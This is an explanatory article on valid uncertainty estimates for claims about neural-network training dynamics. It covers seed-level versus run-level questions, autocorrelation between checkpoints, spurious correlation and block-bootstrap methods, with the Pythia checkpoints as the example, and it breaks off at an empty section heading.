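# Valid uncertainty estimates for claims about training dynamics from correlated checkpoints

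## Runs, seeds, checkpoints and the claims made about them

Research on training dynamics examines how a neural network changes as it learns. A network's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them over many thousands of steps. To find out when some internal structure appeared, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, measure each one, and look for where the measurements change. They might then report that a language model came to represent grammatical number by step 1,000. Such claims usually rest on many measurements of very few networks. Measurements from the same network are correlated, so formulas that treat them as independent give error bars that are far too narrow. Statisticians and econometricians have methods for correlated data, and which one suits a series of checkpoints depends on exactly what the researcher claims.

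### From a training run to a trajectory

At each training step, the program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes how far its predictions were off, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For example, in Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI released for studying training dynamics, each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and training lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023). A run is one complete training from first step to last, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step.

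A random-number generator sets a training run's starting weights and the order of its training text. A single number, the seed, determines the generator's output, so changing the seed changes both. Runs that differ only in their seeds are repetitions of one procedure.

The running example is a public panel of ten seeds with 154 checkpoints each. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more seeds for each of five small Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run has a checkpoint at step 0, ten more at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. One measure on one model size therefore yields 1,540 numbers.

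A typical measure is the accuracy of a linear probe, a tool that *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. For example, researchers run a few thousand sentences through a checkpoint, half with a singular subject and half with a plural one, and record the activations, which are the numbers that one layer computes for each sentence. They then train a very simple classifier to tell singular from plural from those activations alone, and score it on sentences not used in training. An accuracy of 50% is chance level, while 90% means that the layer carries the information in an easily readable form. A run's trajectory is the sequence of accuracies at all 154 of its checkpoints.

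Any change that a researcher reports is a change in a measure, and measures miss some changes in the network. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), the median accuracy of probes for 164 concepts was 0.653 in an untrained network, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the end. The probes' margin, which reflects how far apart the two classes lie, kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. The choice of measure also affects when learning appears to happen. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that the internal states of two Pythia models encode whether a subject is singular or plural before the models' outputs reflect it, so a probe and a test of behaviour would date the same learning differently.

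### Four questions

A sentence such as "the representation changes at step 3,000" can be an answer to any of four questions:

1. Did this run change?
2. When did this run change?
3. Does the procedure produce the change?
4. When does the procedure usually produce it?

The first two claims are about a run, and the others are about a procedure. This distinction follows *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), which separates the artifact, a single trained model, from the procedure that created it (the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function). The paper points out that experiments on a single released model support conclusions about the artifact, but that it is often unclear whether those conclusions hold for the procedure.

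The first and third questions differ more than they seem to. Suppose a researcher has one run, and probe accuracy on 1,000 test sentences rises from 52% at step 0 to 90% at step 143,000. The random choice of sentences gives that 38-point rise an uncertainty of about two percentage points, so this run clearly changed.

The third question can be put as "what share of seeds would show the rise?" The researcher has tried one seed, which showed the rise, so the exact 95% confidence interval (defined below) for that share runs from 2.5% to 100%. Measuring all 154 checkpoints instead of two, or using a test set of a million sentences, would not narrow the interval, because neither adds a second seed.

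Real training procedures do behave this erratically. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took ten Pythia seeds at each of five model sizes and checked when each run learned to continue a repeated string. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned it, and the rest learned it at widely different steps. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it. A researcher who had only one successful small run would answer the first question correctly but could easily get the third wrong.

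Claims about a single run are still worth making. If a study concerns a particular model that people use, that model's own history may be all that matters, regardless of how other seeds would have behaved. The fourth question also differs in kind from the second, because a procedure has a distribution of dates across runs, with a centre and a spread, rather than the one date of a single run, and some runs may have no date at all.

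### Where the randomness comes from

Five sources of chance matter for these questions, and they do not touch all four equally.

A seed controls the initial weights and the data order. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. Initial weights and data order contributed about equally to the spread in final performance, and each generally contributed less than half as much as drawing a new training set. The separate contributions do not simply add up, and the experiment measured final scores, so it is only a loose guide to how much the timing of a change varies. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection makes it possible to examine this directly at one model size. Three of its 160-million-weight runs differ from the original only in the data seed, and three others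 differ only in the weight seed. A new data seed here changes the sequences as well as their order, because the training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences.

A claim about a particular run takes its initial weights as fixed, so they are not a source of error. Data order can be one, depending on the claim. Each batch moves the weights slightly, which makes the measure fluctuate from checkpoint to checkpoint. A researcher who only compares two saved models can ignore these fluctuations, because the claim is only about those two models. But to claim that the process behind the trajectory shifted at step 3,000, the researcher has to show that the shift can be distinguished from the fluctuations.

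**Test items** are the sentences on which the researcher scores the probe. With *n* independent items and a true accuracy *p*, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 90% accuracy, this is three percentage points with 100 items and about one with 1,000. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, write the variance of one run's score as σ² + *v*, where σ² is the variance between seeds and *v* is the variance from the items. A larger test set reduces *v* but not σ²; reducing the effect of σ² on an average score requires more runs. Their formula assumes fresh items for every run, but in practice all runs and checkpoints usually share one test set. Peculiarities of those items can then shift every run's score in the same direction, and averaging over more runs does not remove this error.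 If the shift is the same at every checkpoint, it cancels when one checkpoint's score is subtracted from another's.

**Probe fitting** adds noise because the probe is a small trained model with its own seed. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports probe accuracies under three probe seeds on each of seven language models. The standard deviation ranged from 0.000 to 0.064, and in the worst case the three accuracies were 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625, on both sides of chance. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of about 48 items. With so few items, an accuracy near 0.6 has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so in the worst case probe fitting and item sampling added about the same amount of noise. Estimates of when a feature appears also vary between seeds. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed a single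 run of the language model OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 steps and put the onset of one kind of moral distinction at step 5,000 on average over four seeds, with a range from 4,000 to 7,000. These must be measurement seeds, since there was only one training run.

How a researcher picks the probe also matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training 100 probes and keeping the one with the best validation score. Its error bars for probes cover chance variation in that selection, and the paper treats test-set noise as a separate problem that needs a different method.

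**Checkpoint spacing** limits how precisely a change can be dated. If the probe fails at step 2,000 and succeeds at step 3,000, the date of the change is censored, meaning it is known only to lie in that range. Baherwani and colleagues use the midpoint as their estimate. In the running example, the gaps between checkpoints are tiny at the very start, then 488 steps between steps 512 and 1,000, and 1,000 steps after that. A 1,000-step gap is trivial at step 100,000, but at step 1,000 it doubles the step count, and a good deal happens during that part of training. He and colleagues locate a reorganisation of Pythia's output layer between roughly steps 512 and 1,600, a window that contains two of the 154 checkpoints.

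| Source | Did this run change? | When did this run change? | Does the procedure produce it? | When does it usually? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | No effect | No effect | Yes | Yes |
| Data order | Only as jitter | Only as jitter | Yes | Yes |
| Test items | Yes | Yes | Yes, and more runs may not help | Yes, and more runs may not help |
| Probe fitting | Yes | Yes | Yes, less with more runs | Yes, less with more runs |
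| Checkpoint spacing | Only if the change comes and goes between checkpoints | Yes | Only if the change comes and goes between checkpoints | Yes |

### Standard errors, intervals and the ordinary bootstrap

Suppose the researcher has all ten runs and wants the average rise in probe accuracy from step 0 to step 143,000. In this invented example, the ten rises are 21, 24, 25, 27, 28, 30, 31, 32, 35 and 37 percentage points, with a mean of 29. Another ten seeds would have given a somewhat different mean. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the estimate over imagined repetitions of the study. For a mean of *n* independent values, the textbook estimate of the standard error is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the values. Here *s* is 4.99 and the estimated standard error is 1.58 percentage points.

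A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a rule that is meant to contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The rule's coverage is how often the range actually contains it. A rule meant to have 95% coverage is a bad rule if it achieves only 60%. For small samples, the usual range is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple comes from Student's *t* distribution and is 2.26 for ten values, which gives a range of 25.4 to 32.6.

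A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect. If each seed were equally likely to raise or lower the accuracy, the probability that all ten would move it in the same direction is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With a single run, the same calculation gives 1, however large the rise. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misinterpretations of p-values and confidence intervals are widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training. A p-value of 0.002 does not mean there is a 0.2% probability of no effect. Similarly, the 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the truth over many studies, not the probability that the interval 25.4 to 32.6 contains it.

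Formulas like *s*/√*n* exist for means and for few other quantities. The bootstrap replaces the formula with computation. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains the idea as follows: one would like to draw many samples from the population, cannot, and so draws them from an estimate of the population, normally the sample itself. For the ten rises it works like this:

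1. Draw ten values from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw. One such resample is 24, 24, 27, 28, 28, 28, 31, 32, 37, 37. Some seeds occur twice or three times, others not at all.
2. Compute the mean of the resample, here 29.6.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the 10,000 means as the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% of them as a confidence interval, the so-called percentile interval.

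For these data, the four steps give a bootstrap standard error of 1.50 and an interval of about 26.1 to 31.9, and they would also work for a median or a ratio. The standard error and the interval's width are both smaller than the textbook ones, which is a known defect. Hesterberg shows that for well-behaved data, the percentile interval from ten values misses on each side about 4.8% of the time instead of 2.5%, so its coverage is about 90% instead of 95%. With five values, coverage is about 85%. *Represented Is Not Computed (2026)*, an interpretability study with three networks, sensibly bootstraps over seeds and calls the resulting intervals descriptive summaries.

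Step 1 poses a larger danger. Drawing values independently and with equal probability treats the observations as independent draws from one distribution. That is reasonable for ten runs with ten different seeds, but not for the checkpoints pooled from those runs.

Suppose each run's accuracy stays constant over its last 100 checkpoints. The researcher pools them and now has 1,000 rises, with each of the ten original values appearing 100 times. The ordinary bootstrap returns an interval from 28.7 to 29.3, ten times narrower than before, although the repeated values add no information about the procedure. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and describes a simulation with a million data packets from a single run as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Its remedy is to reduce each run to one number and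 resample the runs.

That works for the third and fourth questions if there are enough runs, but not for the first two when the evidence is a single trajectory. Real checkpoints are not exact copies of each other, so 154 of them hold more information about their own run than one would, but less than 154 independent observations would. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would hold the same amount of information, and it depends on how strongly neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

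## Why checkpoints from one run are not independent observations

Each training step adds a small update to the existing weights, so every checkpoint starts from the one before it. Late in training, 1,000 updates leave most of the network's behaviour unchanged, so a network that gets a test sentence wrong at step 100,000 will usually still get it wrong at step 101,000. Because all checkpoints are also evaluated on the same test sentences, neighbouring checkpoints have similar measured values.

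### Trend and fluctuation

The measure at checkpoint *t* is the sum of a trend and a fluctuation, *y*ₜ = *m*ₜ + *e*ₜ. The trend *m*ₜ is the level the measure has reached through learning, and the fluctuation *e*ₜ is what the latest batches and the measurement add to it. A climb in probe accuracy from 52% to 90% over a run is trend, while a dip from 90% to 89% that recovers at the next checkpoint is probably fluctuation. The researcher sees only the sum and needs an assumption to split it, such as that the trend is smooth.

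Fluctuations between checkpoints can be as large as the effects researchers look for. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a language model on artificial bracket strings first improves its later judgements of grammar. For one model with 500 million weights, the gain at step 10,000 was 2.93 percentage points. The average over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000 was −0.28 points, and only two of the six showed a gain. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on a set of science questions ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of training for models with a billion weights.

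### Autocorrelation and long-run variance

Suppose for now that the trend is flat and a researcher wants the measure's average level over *n* checkpoints. The precision of that average depends on how the fluctuations are correlated across checkpoints.

The autocovariance at lag *k*, *γ*ₖ, is the covariance between fluctuations *k* checkpoints apart, so *γ*₀ is the ordinary variance. The autocorrelation *ρ*ₖ = *γ*ₖ/*γ*₀ is 1 at lag 0 and usually shrinks towards 0 as the lag grows.

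The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms. Among *n* checkpoints there are *n* variances and *n* − *k* pairs at lag *k*, and each pair counts twice. The variance of the average is therefore

(1/*n*) × [*γ*₀ + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/*n*) *γ*ₖ], summing over *k* from 1 to *n* − 1.

If the autocovariances fall to nearly zero well before lag *n*, the factor 1 − *k*/*n* hardly matters, and the bracket approaches the long-run variance, *γ*₀ + 2(*γ*₁ + *γ*₂ + *γ*₃ + …). The textbook formula *s*/√*n* includes only the first term, *γ*₀. With positive autocorrelation, the omitted part is positive and can be many times larger than *γ*₀.

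### What 100 checkpoints are worth

The simplest model of a dependent series is the first-order autoregression. Each fluctuation is a fraction *ρ* of the previous one plus a fresh random shock:

*e*ₜ = *ρe*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ.

A fluctuation then fades by the factor *ρ* at every checkpoint, so the autocorrelation at lag *k* is *ρ*ᵏ. The sum *ρ* + *ρ*² + *ρ*³ + … equals *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), which makes the long-run variance

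*γ*₀ × [1 + 2*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)] = *γ*₀ × (1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*).

The effective sample size for the average of *n* values is therefore *n*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*). For 100 checkpoints with *ρ* = 0.9, it is 100 × 0.1/1.9, or about 5, and keeping the factor 1 − *k*/*n* gives 5.8. The textbook standard error is too small by a factor of more than four, and a 95% interval based on it covers the true mean only about a third of the time.

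Saving more checkpoints from the same stretch of training barely helps, because closer checkpoints are more alike. Suppose that the correlation is 0.9 at a distance of 1,000 steps and decays at the same rate over other distances. A span of 100,000 steps then gives:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Correlation between neighbours | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5 | 0.12 | 3.9 |
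| 10,000 | 10 | 0.35 | 4.8 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.90 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 5.3 |

Going from 10 checkpoints to 1,000 in the same run adds the equivalent of half an independent observation. Denser checkpoints still help show when a change happened, and they average out noise that is drawn independently at each checkpoint, such as the random seed of a newly fitted probe.

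The same arithmetic limits methods that average neighbouring checkpoints. *MaP* (2025), a framework for evaluating models during training, merges the weights of the last *N* checkpoints and gives the reduction in noise variance as up to a factor of *N*. The reduction would reach *N* if the noise were independent. If the noise in neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of 0.9, merging ten of them would cut the variance by a factor of only 1.4.

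Dependence also distorts the estimate of noise. Heineman and colleagues measure noise by the standard deviation of a run's last few scores, and they assume the scores are independent and normally distributed when working out how many are enough. With *ρ* = 0.9, five consecutive scores would typically show a standard deviation only 43% of the true one, because slow fluctuations shift all five together. Their check on real scores could not have revealed this, because they drew 1,000 subsets from 30 checkpoints. Only 26 sets of five consecutive checkpoints exist among 30, so most subsets of five must have mixed distant checkpoints. The independence assumption may be close to the truth for a benchmark whose scores vary sharply between adjacent checkpoints.

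Estimates of *ρ* from short trajectories tend to be too low. With a true value of 0.9 and 100 checkpoints, the average estimate is about 0.86, which raises the apparent effective sample size from 5 to more than 7. The calculation also does not account for errors that all checkpoints share. If the test sentences are too hard by the same amount throughout, subtracting the trajectory's average removes that error from the autocorrelations but leaves the average itself wrong. Real fluctuations also may not follow a first-order autoregression, which is one reason to resample blocks of consecutive checkpoints instead of relying on the autoregression's formula.

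### A trajectory is not stationary

A series is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its mean, variance and autocorrelations, stay the same over time. The formulas above assume stationarity, but a training run violates this assumption because training is meant to change the model.

The learning rate, which scales every update, changes throughout the run. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) describes the Pythia schedule, in which the learning rate rises for the first 1,430 steps (the warm-up) and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Smaller updates usually make fluctuations smaller and neighbouring checkpoints more alike, so a noise estimate from the middle of training can be too large for the end and too small for the beginning. Even over the last 43,000 steps, when many measures look flat, the learning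 rate falls by about two-thirds.

Measured quantities also drift in level during training. In *Basic facts about language models during training*, the AI company Conjecture measured the Pythia models every 1,000 steps. The overall size of the weights in the feed-forward layers rose quickly, peaked between the 20th and 40th checkpoints, and then declined or, in the largest model, levelled off. Conjecture suggests that the end of the warm-up might explain the many changes around checkpoint 20. A warm-up of 1,430 steps ends far too early to explain changes near step 20,000, although Conjecture used an early release in which the schedules differed somewhat between model sizes.

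Uneven spacing makes the correlation between checkpoints harder to summarize. Of the 154 Pythia checkpoints, 12 fall within the warm-up. Consecutive checkpoints are one step apart at the start of the list and 1,000 steps apart at the end, so a single lag-1 autocorrelation for the whole list is not meaningful. Dropping the early checkpoints leaves an evenly spaced series, but the model still does not learn the same amount in each interval.

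The sampling noise in accuracy also varies over the run. With 1,000 test sentences, the noise falls from 1.6 percentage points at 50% accuracy to 0.3 points at 99%, so the fluctuations shrink as the probe improves, even if the network is no steadier.

### Two measures that drift together

Researchers often want to know whether two things develop together, such as whether probe accuracy rises as an attention head becomes more specialised. Correlating the two measures across checkpoints, though the obvious approach, gives badly misleading results.

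Economists met this problem with series such as national income and the money supply. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long. A random walk is the autoregression with *ρ* = 1, so each value is the previous one plus a new shock, with no pull back toward a mean. The standard test divides the estimated slope by its standard error and counts a ratio beyond about 2 as significant, which should happen in 5% of unrelated pairs. In the simulations, about three-quarters of the pairs were significant. The average size of the ratio was 4.5 instead of 0.8, and a 5% rate would have required a cut-off of 11.2. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, the test result was significant 96% of the time.

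More data do not help, because Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that for independent random walks the ratio grows without limit as the series get longer. The growth is roughly proportional to the square root of the length, so 154 values would give an average ratio of about 8. Phillips also found that the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is near 2 when neighbouring residuals (the errors left after fitting the line) are unrelated and near 0 when they are almost identical, goes to zero. A low value is therefore a warning that the test is invalid.

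Unrelated series that return to a fixed level can also appear correlated. Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, found this for positively autocorrelated stationary series, whatever their length. Granger and Newbold quote a formula for the size of the effect. For two unrelated first-order autoregressions of length *n*, the variance of their sample correlation is about (1 + *ρ*₁*ρ*₂)/[*n*(1 − *ρ*₁*ρ*₂)], where *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are their autocorrelations at lag 1. With *n* = 100 and both autocorrelations at 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.31, but the usual test assumes 0.10, so roughly half of such pairs would pass as significant. The effective sample size is about 10 for this correlation but about 5 for the mean of either series, because it depends on the quantity being estimated as well as on the data.

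Measures of a network in training usually have a trend on top of their autocorrelated fluctuations, which makes high correlations even more likely. Any two measures that rise in a straight line have a correlation of exactly 1. *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) found that in one 7-billion-weight model the average size of the weights and of the activations fell during training, while the largest weights moved further from the typical ones. Each pair of these measures would correlate strongly, positively or negatively, whether or not one affects the other. Conjecture found that the largest activations in Pythia rise, peak and decline much as the feed-forward weights do, and reasoned that large weights probably produce the large activations. The matching shapes are weak evidence for this explanation, though it may well be true, because many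 other quantities in the same networks follow the same course.

### Differencing and detrending

The usual first remedy is differencing, which means correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next instead of the levels. This works for random walks because their changes are independent. In Granger and Newbold's simulations with one explanatory variable, differencing cut the rate of false findings from 76% to 8%, close to the intended 5%.

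Differencing suits checkpoint data less well, for three reasons. First, the measurements are noisy. Granger and Newbold also simulated random walks with independent noise added, which roughly resembles measuring a slowly changing network with an imprecise probe. After differencing, the test still found relationships about twice as often as it should, because noise that raises one change lowers the next.

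Second, differencing discards much of the signal. A 38-point rise over 143 intervals averages about a quarter of a point per interval. If the noise in each accuracy is independent with a standard deviation of one point, the noise in each change has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Testing every checkpoint on the same sentences reduces the noise in the changes, but a gradual rise remains hard to see.

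The third problem is the most serious for learning curves. Differencing turns a straight trend into a constant, but most measures change quickly at first and slowly later, and their differences follow the same pattern. For example, two noiseless measures might approach their final values exponentially, with time constants of 10,000 and 20,000 steps. Over the 143 evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints, the correlation is 0.95 both between their levels and between their differences.

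Detrending, the other common remedy, fits a line or curve to the trajectory and analyses the residuals. It fails if the series is a random walk. Nelson and Kang showed in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that a straight line explains about 44% of the variance of a random walk with no trend, regardless of the walk's length. On such data, tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one, and pairs of detrended random walks still show spurious correlation. Their earlier paper, *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981), found that the residuals appear to cycle with a period of 0.83 times the sample length. For a Pythia run, that would be one slow swing of about 119,000 steps, which a researcher could easily mistake for two phases of learning.

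McCallum argues in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that the danger is less serious, because a spurious regression nearly always leaves strongly autocorrelated residuals, and a careful researcher would notice them and re-estimate with a correction. In McCallum's simulations, the corrected tests rejected about as often as they should. Nelson and Kang had earlier found that one such correction only partly removes the bias in tests for a trend. The two results concern different tests, so both can be right. Such corrections typically subtract *ρ* times the previous value from each value, which is almost differencing when *ρ* is near 1. They do not remove a curved trend that two measures share.

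Runs with other seeds provide a better way to remove the trend, because they require no assumption about its shape. With ten runs, a researcher can subtract the ten-run average at each checkpoint and check whether a run that is ahead on one measure is also ahead on the other. The deviations are still correlated within each run, so the evidence amounts to ten observations rather than 1,540.

### Does earlier movement predict later movement?

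If training moved the weights steadily in one direction, a few checkpoints would determine the rest. In a random walk, past moves would not help predict future ones, although neighbouring checkpoints would still be very similar. Recent work has measured how real runs compare with these two cases.

Wang, Tang and Qi took public Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and compared the direction of each weight's latest move with the direction of its net movement over the next five checkpoints. Chance agreement is 50%, but in the weight matrices, which do most of the network's computation, agreement fell below that, to a low of about 42% in the models with 70 and 160 million weights. A weight that had just gone up was slightly more likely to come down over the next 5,000 steps. Biases and normalisation parameters, a tiny share of the total, kept their direction more often at all 123 points measured,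 in all six model sizes compared. Within the matrices, the researchers also found small groups of weights whose movement was much more predictable. These groups made up about 6% of the observations, and most did not stay that predictable for long. Wang, Tang and Qi caution that the results depend on checkpoint spacing and on how far ahead the comparison looks.

Checkpoints can be correlated even when agreement is below 50%. A first-order autoregression also tends to reverse its latest move, because it keeps returning to its average. If each weight followed one, 43% agreement would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75 between neighbouring checkpoints, and 143 checkpoints would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because weights also drift and a probe's accuracy depends on many weights at once. The paper treats a return to an average as a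 possibility to examine.

In some later stages of training, weights seem to move more steadily than a random walk would. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. They fitted a straight line to each weight's path. The share of variance explained, *R*², was typically near 0.8, compared with about 0.4 when the same base model learned from worked examples. Nelson and Kang found an *R*² of 0.44 for random walks, so only the 0.8 is evidence of steady movement. In a stronger test of steady movement, models made by extending the lines to later steps performed almost as well as models trained to those steps.

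An *R*² close to 1 can mislead. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reduced each weight matrix's path to its most important direction and found that the position along it was nearly linear in time, with *R*² above 0.98 for most matrices. But the same procedure gives an *R*² of about 0.96 for a random walk in very many dimensions, because the walk's position along its main direction traces a quarter of a sine wave, which is almost straight. Prediction is again better evidence, and the paper's method uses the first 125 steps to forecast the weights at step 500 or 1,000.

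Because of these differences between kinds of weights and stages of training, a researcher cannot reuse a value of *ρ* from another study. The researcher has to estimate *ρ* for the measure and stretch of training being studied, and a single run may contain only a handful of effective observations.

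## Block bootstraps and related methods for a single run

Suppose probe accuracy in a Pythia run has levelled off by step 100,000, and a researcher wants a confidence interval for the level it fluctuates around afterwards. The run has 44 checkpoints from that point on, and neighbouring checkpoints tend to be high or low together. The ordinary bootstrap draws checkpoints one at a time, which loses this correlation and makes the average look too precise. The block bootstrap instead draws stretches of consecutive checkpoints, which preserves the correlations within each stretch.

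### Four ways to draw blocks

Every block bootstrap follows the same routine for a trajectory of *n* values:

1. Choose a block length *ℓ*.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them end to end until the resample has *n* values.
3. Compute the statistic of interest, such as the average, on the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and read off the standard error and the percentile interval as in the ordinary bootstrap.

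The methods differ in the blocks they allow. Take 12 checkpoints and blocks of three:

- Carlstein's method of 1986 uses non-overlapping blocks, so the choice is between checkpoints 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12.
- Moving blocks, which Künsch proposed in 1989 and Liu and Singh in 1992, can start at any checkpoint that leaves room for a full block. There are ten of them. Checkpoint 6 belongs to three blocks and checkpoint 1 to only one, so the ends of the trajectory appear too rarely.
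- Circular blocks correct this by joining the end of the series to its start. Checkpoints 11, 12 and 1 then form a block, and every checkpoint belongs to three of the 12 blocks.
- The stationary bootstrap, which Politis and Romano introduced in 1994, draws blocks of random length. It starts at a random checkpoint. After each value, it moves on to the next checkpoint with probability 1 − 1/*ℓ* and jumps to a new random one with probability 1/*ℓ*, so blocks have an average length of *ℓ*. Fixed-length blocks put the seams at regular positions, which makes the resample non-stationary even if the original series was stationary. Random lengths avoid that.

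All four methods assume that the series is stationary and that its autocorrelations die out fairly quickly. They also need blocks much longer than the lags over which the series is correlated, but much shorter than the series itself. *A Note on the Stationary Bootstrap's Variance* (Nordman, 2009) gives each method's errors for the average of such a series. Let *V* be the long-run variance, which a block bootstrap has to estimate, and let *G* = 2(*γ*₁ + 2*γ*₂ + 3*γ*₃ + …), where *γ*ₖ is the autocovariance at lag *k*.

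The estimate of *V* is biased by about −*G*/*ℓ* under all four methods, because each seam separates values that were neighbours and the resample loses their correlation. The variance of the estimate is about 2*V*²*ℓ*/*n* for non-overlapping blocks and the stationary bootstrap, and two-thirds of that for moving and circular blocks. Nordman showed that the first two methods have equal variance in large samples. Statisticians had previously believed that random block lengths gave the stationary bootstrap more than twice the variance of non-overlapping blocks.

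Overlapping blocks are better in theory, but Horowitz (2018) notes in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* that the gain is often tiny in practice. Block length matters much more than whether the blocks overlap.

### Choosing the block length

Short blocks cut too many correlations and give a standard error that is too small. Long blocks leave so few separate pieces that the standard error becomes erratic. Adding the squared bias to the variance and minimising the sum gives the best length for non-overlapping blocks and the stationary bootstrap:

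*ℓ* = (*G*/*V*)^(2/3) × *n*^(1/3).

For moving and circular blocks, the best length is about 14% greater.

Researchers often remember only the *n*^(1/3) factor in the formula for block length. That factor alone gives about 30 blocks of 5 for 154 checkpoints, but only about 7 blocks of 3 for 20 checkpoints. Seven blocks are too few for a reliable uncertainty estimate. Even if the blocks were independent, a standard deviation computed from their averages would typically be off by almost 30%, and a percentile interval from so few values covers the truth less than 90% of the time.

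The other factor in the formula can make things much worse. In a first-order autoregression, *G*/*V* is 2*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*²), which grows quickly as the correlation *ρ* between neighbours approaches 1. The best lengths for moving blocks are then:

| Correlation between neighbours | 154 checkpoints: block length (whole blocks that fit) | 20 checkpoints: block length (whole blocks that fit) |
|---|---|---|
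| 0.3 | 5 (30) | 2 (10) |
| 0.5 | 7 (22) | 4 (5) |
| 0.8 | 17 (9) | 8 (2) |
| 0.9 | 27 (5) | 14 (1) |

Blocks of 5 suit 154 checkpoints only if the correlation between adjacent checkpoints is about 0.3. If the correlation is 0.9, blocks of 5 capture about a fifth of the variance of the average. The standard error is then less than half of what it should be, and a 95% interval covers the true level about 63% of the time. Blocks of 27 would capture about half of the variance, so the interval would still be too narrow. With 20 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, no block length gives a reliable interval.

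These calculations assume evenly spaced checkpoints. In the Pythia series, this requires dropping the checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, which barely changes the results.

Researchers have to estimate *G* and *V*. The usual automatic rule, published by Politis and White in 2004, finds the lag after which the sample autocorrelations stay close to zero, which for 154 values means within about 0.24. It then estimates *G* and *V* from autocorrelations up to twice that lag, with less weight on the longer lags, and puts them into the formula. For the stationary bootstrap, the original version used the mistaken variance and chose blocks that were too short. Nordman corrected it in 2009, as did Patton, Politis and White. The corrected length is 0.87 times the length for circular blocks.

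Automatic rules for choosing the block length need a lot of data. In *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap*, Nordman and Lahiri (2014) compared two other general-purpose selectors for moving blocks. At best, the error of one shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many observations. The error of the other shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/7), so halving it takes about 11 times as many. Neither is likely to be accurate with a single training run. It is therefore sensible to report the interval for several block lengths and to distrust a conclusion that holds for only one of them.

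The best block length also depends on the quantity being estimated. The *n*^(1/3) rate applies to a bias or a variance. Horowitz gives *n*^(1/4) for the probability that a test statistic exceeds a limit in one direction, and *n*^(1/5) for the probability that it exceeds a limit in either direction.

Even with the best block length, the coverage error of plain block-bootstrap intervals shrinks only as *n*^(−1/3), according to *Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (2008), so halving the error takes eight times as many observations. The paper's remedy is to bootstrap each resample again with blocks half as long. With blocks of length *ℓ*, the first round has a bias proportional to 1/*ℓ*. The second round's bias relative to the first is proportional to 2/*ℓ* − 1/*ℓ* = 1/*ℓ*, so the researcher can measure it and use it to cancel the first bias. This improves the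 rate to *n*^(−2/3). The result is for long series, however, and halving a block of 5 leaves only two or three observations per block.

### Alternatives to resampling blocks

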